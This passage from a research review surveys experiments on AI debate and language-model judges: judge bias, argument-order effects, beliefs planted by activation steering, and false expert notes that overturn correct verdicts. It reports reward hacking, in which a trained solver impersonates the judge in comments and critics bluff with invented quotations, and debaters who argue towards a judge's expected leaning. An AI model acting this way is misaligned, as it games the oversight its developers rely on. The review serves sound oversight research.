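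In Si and colleagues' experiment, which had no rival debaters, people who read only the relevant Wikipedia passages did about as well as people who read explanations for both sides. A test of AI debate could also include a condition with only the passages, since a judge who can read the evidence may not need to hear a debate about it.

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a debate between several AI personas on controversial issues with a more traditional presentation of retrieved information, instead of with a lone partisan. According to Carro and colleagues, the debate did not shift people's beliefs more overall, but it had a buffering effect on those with a strong tendency towards bias. This resembles the 1972 pattern, in which the form of presentation mattered only for biased judges. However, the study did not compare debate with a single speaker setting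 out both cases, and a change in belief is not necessarily a change towards the truth.

The missing comparison would be easy to run, because the AI systems in a debate are often copies of one model. Researchers could show half the judges a finished debate attributed to two rivals, and give the other half the same text as one AI's account of the arguments for and against. As with the judges in 1972, only the apparent source would differ. A third group could read two cases that one AI had written without an opponent to answer. If that group did worse than the other two, the benefit of rivalry would come from the arguments it produces rather than from how judges react to a partisan.

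## Language models as judges of AI debates

Training by debate would take far more verdicts than people could supply, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge. A model has no personal experience, so experimenters have had to decide what counts as bias in a model.

### What counts as a leaning

The simplest candidate for a model's prior bias is the answer it gives before it reads the debate. Researchers recorded the same kind of answer from participants in the human studies. But a model's first answer often rests on facts from its training data, so it is closer to knowledge than to prejudice.

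Researchers can also write a belief into the model's standing instructions. Carro and colleagues created grounded judges by giving models a true general belief in this way and erroneous judges by giving them a false one, and had both judge the same debates.

A more direct method changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. Carro and colleagues recorded the activations of three small models answering as, for example, an astronomer or a person with a lifelong fear of flying. Subtracting the average for the model's ordinary answers gave a direction v, scaled to length one. They then stopped the activations h from falling below a threshold τ along that direction. Whenever h·v was less than τ, they replaced h with

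h + (τ − h·v)v,

which brings it exactly up to the threshold.

The wording of a question can unintentionally have a similar effect. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models' accuracy varied a good deal with how a question was phrased. For instance, asking which health risks science has proven for the flavouring MSG presupposes that it has proven some. They treat a model's answer as a weighted mixture of the answers it would give under different hidden assumptions, and a leading question as changing those weights. By comparing the model's activations for opposite phrasings, they found a direction they could add or subtract to counter the slant. The right amount varied from question to question, so their method blends the answers the model gives at several amounts.

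Most of the results below come from judges whose beliefs were assigned in written instructions, which makes their mistakes hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues told each judge to take its assigned belief into account and "not rely on general knowledge". If the assigned belief is that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, the judge can't conclude that the United States held back an existing market for supersonic flights without contradicting that belief. A model that sticks to the belief may therefore be following instructions rather than misjudging the debate. The instructions also allowed the judge to change its view if the debate provided strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mixed results may reflect how models balance the two demands. The student judges of 1972, by contrast, were not told to keep expecting guilt. Researchers could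 test whether a model was only following instructions by deleting the assigned belief after the debate and asking the question again, in which case the model should return to its own answer.

Fuller's worry about judging too early also applies only imperfectly to a model that reads a finished transcript. The model has the whole text before it produces a verdict, so it can't stop listening partway through a hearing. It can still give one part of the transcript too much weight, or take a position in the opening lines of its written reasoning and defend it to the end. A model that questions a consultant between rounds, or runs its own checks before deciding, is closer to the judge Fuller had in mind.

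### Debates with and without an assigned belief

The table shows how often five commercial models answered correctly before and after a debate in the study by Carro and colleagues. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, as in the human experiment.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief | Average of the two beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
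| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

Models with no assigned belief answered most questions correctly before the debate, and debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and changed 2 of its 168 right answers to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 wrong answers but changed 17 right ones to wrong. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time, but the drop in accuracy is not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

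When the judge is assigned a belief, the results depend on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under both beliefs, and its average rose by ten points. GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief it was assigned. With a false belief, it was right in only 5.6% of cases after the debate, compared with 90% without an assigned belief. Given how often it can answer correctly, it seems more likely that GPT-5.2 was following its instructions than that it was persuaded of the false answer.

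Claude Sonnet 4 also moved towards its assigned belief, by 2 points when the belief was true and 5 when it was false. Either change alone could easily be due to chance. The pattern is more convincing because it also appeared when the question after the debate concerned a different claim on the same topic, and in all seven experiments with panels of judges. A debate always includes a case for the assigned belief, so it may give a judge inclined to keep that belief reasons to do so.

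Claude Sonnet 4 is the only judge in the study that also judged consultancy with an assigned belief, so its results allow a rough test of the 1972 interaction.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| False belief | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
| Gap between them, in points | 78 → 85 | 81 → 54 |

The 1972 result would suggest a smaller final gap after debate than after consultancy, but the gap was 31 points larger, much more than chance would plausibly explain. The smaller gap after consultancy does not reflect better judging, because the single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and pulled both groups of judges towards 50% accuracy. Final accuracy averaged 48% after consultancy and 51% after debate, which was not a significant difference.

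### Small models and panels

Debate did not help the three small open models that Carro and colleagues tested, and it may have hurt their performance. When the models had no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 72% to 48%, a significant drop. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 74% to 63% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 68% to 59%, but neither drop was significant.

The order of the arguments caused much of the trouble. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. The calculation that estimated how often human judges followed their leaning can also estimate how often a model follows a preference for the first argument. By this estimate, order decides 83.3 − 42.4 = 41% of Llama's debates, and the model gets 42.4 / 59.1 = 72% of the others right. For Gemma, with 67.7% and 27.3%, order decides 40% and the success rate in the rest is 46%, no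 better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the advantage of going first, but a judge like Llama would give opposite verdicts in the two orders in about two debates out of five.

Changing a model's activations was a weak way to plant a false belief. When it was used alone, Llama and Qwen chose the false specific claim only about a third of the time, roughly as often as they would have without it. It also damaged Gemma's knowledge, so that even judges steered towards true beliefs were less accurate before the debate. Written instructions worked better, and combining them with a persona and steered activations worked best on average. With all three, the accuracy of Qwen judges given false beliefs fell from 31% before the debate to 4% after it, and none switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

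Panels of models did not solve the problem either. When two of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, their majority vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. When four of seven copies had it, the majority vote was right 17% of the time before the debate and 21% after.

Letting the copies discuss the case mostly produced conformity. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. However, Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these panels, about 4% of the total, could account for most of the drop.

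Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%, although the debate itself had not improved their answers. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

Rahman and colleagues had much better results from model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and views on COVID-19. After a debate, the judges with these personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges.

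Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how far the assigned belief overrode what the model already knew. The general beliefs they assigned practically determined the answer to the specific question, and 87% of their models' first answers matched the assigned belief. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a persona who distrusts vaccines can still give the right answer about cloth masks. This explains why their judges did not end up near 50%, but not why a persona should be better than no persona.

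The judges in both studies are older and weaker than the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would judge. An order effect as large as Llama's may occur only in small models.

### A judge with a note in the file

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied somewhat newer models in a role closer to that of the continental judge. Without a debate, each model had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a bug or moving a database, and could first run code, query the database and inspect files.

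The researchers ran each judge three times on every case and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one extra sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion from the judge's. When the judge's original verdict had been right, the added sentence was false, yet it overturned up to 40% of those verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

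In one case the judge confirmed, both with and without the note, that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely. It passed the agent when the note was absent but failed it when the note was included.

Participants in the Mannheim experiments on the investigation file could only read a transcript. Brown and colleagues supplied the side of the comparison that Damaska had found missing by testing judges that investigate for themselves, with and without a prior opinion. Being able to gather evidence did not protect these judges from the opinion's influence. But the opinion was a note that gave a verdict without evidence, whereas a real file contains witness summaries that a judge can check. The experiment also had no advocates, so it can't show whether an opponent would have exposed the mistake.

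Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, and the judges had no way to know that the researchers had invented this one. They also took some account of how reliable the source seemed. In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note from a domain expert had more influence than one from another language model, and a note with "definitely" had more than one with "might". Yet even a note from a reviewer who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten, although a judge that has just counted the rows has little reason to defer to such a reviewer.

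Three models then classified each harmful change by comparing the judge's runs with and without the note. In about 70% of the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated properly, stated the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking early or made up evidence. These classifications rely on what the judges wrote, which can be a poor guide to what produced their answers. Opus 4.7 was also both a judge and one of the three classifiers.

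Among the Claude judges, longer investigations correlated with more harmful changes, at about 0.2. Hard cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this does not show that investigating caused the harmful changes. The correlation was negative for the open-weight models.

A note claiming failure did more damage than one claiming success on four of the five sets of tasks. If people share this asymmetry, the 1972 result might not hold for people who lean towards acquittal.

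Adding a line to the instructions that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%. It also cut helpful changes, in which a true note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Whether the warning is worth having depends on how often the judge would be right when it disagrees with a note. If that share is a, the warning pays when

0.13a > 0.18(1 − a),

or when a is above 58%. For a judge that is usually wrong in such disagreements, the warning would do more harm than good.

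### When an opponent helps the judge

A judge can treat an opponent's objection much like an expert's note. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only judges that checked what the opponent said.

In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution with no critic. Everyone can see the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden facts to reveal.

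Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of these pairs gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

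In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objection instead of just reporting it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed right verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. Because both unsuccessful pairs lacked both a better critic and a judge that worked through the objection, the five pairs can't show which matters more.

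The judges in this study also had leanings of their own. Two of the three successful judges tended to approve wrong solutions, while the third, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject correct ones. The critic mostly helped the first two reject wrong solutions and helped Opus 4.5 accept correct ones. This suggests that an independent critic can counter a leaning in either direction, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not assign the leanings and only one judge leaned towards rejection.

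The critic could agree with the proposer, so it was not really an advocate. The judges' improvement may therefore have come from hearing a second opinion, with little contribution from rivalry. Further exchanges between the proposer and critic added almost nothing, and the judge gave the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was nearly as accurate as in a full debate, where it was right about 77% of the time. Either the debaters were not really answering each other or the judge gained little from their answers. For these models, most of debate's benefit over a single consultant seems to have come from the judge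 hearing both sides.

### Debaters who adapt to the judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debaters appeal to a judge's leaning. The researchers first asked four models for their views on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They then described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

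The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality. When the debaters spoke in turn, it favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models, whereas the small models in the 2026 study favoured whichever argument they read first. The formats may explain the difference. Both sides wrote each round at the same time in the 2026 debates, but in the sequential 2025 debates the second speaker could answer the first and had the last word, so some of its advantage may have come from better arguments.

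Models were also more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than exposing a lie. But the judge may already have shared the debaters' views. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, and models with similar training probably have similar views on moral dilemmas. If so, a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view as well.

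A different model compared individual arguments without being told which ones their author agreed with, and it rated those against the author's own view as clearer and more relevant. This makes the first interpretation harder to accept, because models apparently don't argue badly for positions they reject. Asking Haiku for its own answers before the debates would have shown how much of the advantage came from agreement.

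### Training against a fixed judge

The debaters in these experiments had little information about their judge, apart from the descriptions given in the 2025 study. Training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what a judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit those mistakes instead of doing the task better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable votes.

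Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed

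(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. Two points is a modest gain. The stability matters more, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge. They also report a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

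Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but the instructions made no lasting difference, because training turned both into the same fault-finding opponent. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study was free to agree with the proposer, but it would probably stop agreeing if it were rewarded for every rejected solution.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Replies had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their critics were not trained to win and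 so made fewer false accusations for the proposer to answer.

The judge's preference for long answers was about style, and cutting the critic's word count was enough to contain it. A preference for particular answers would be harder to contain, because a debater could appeal to it in a single sentence. Kenton and colleagues did not give their judge such a preference, and in mathematics the judge could at least check the working itself.
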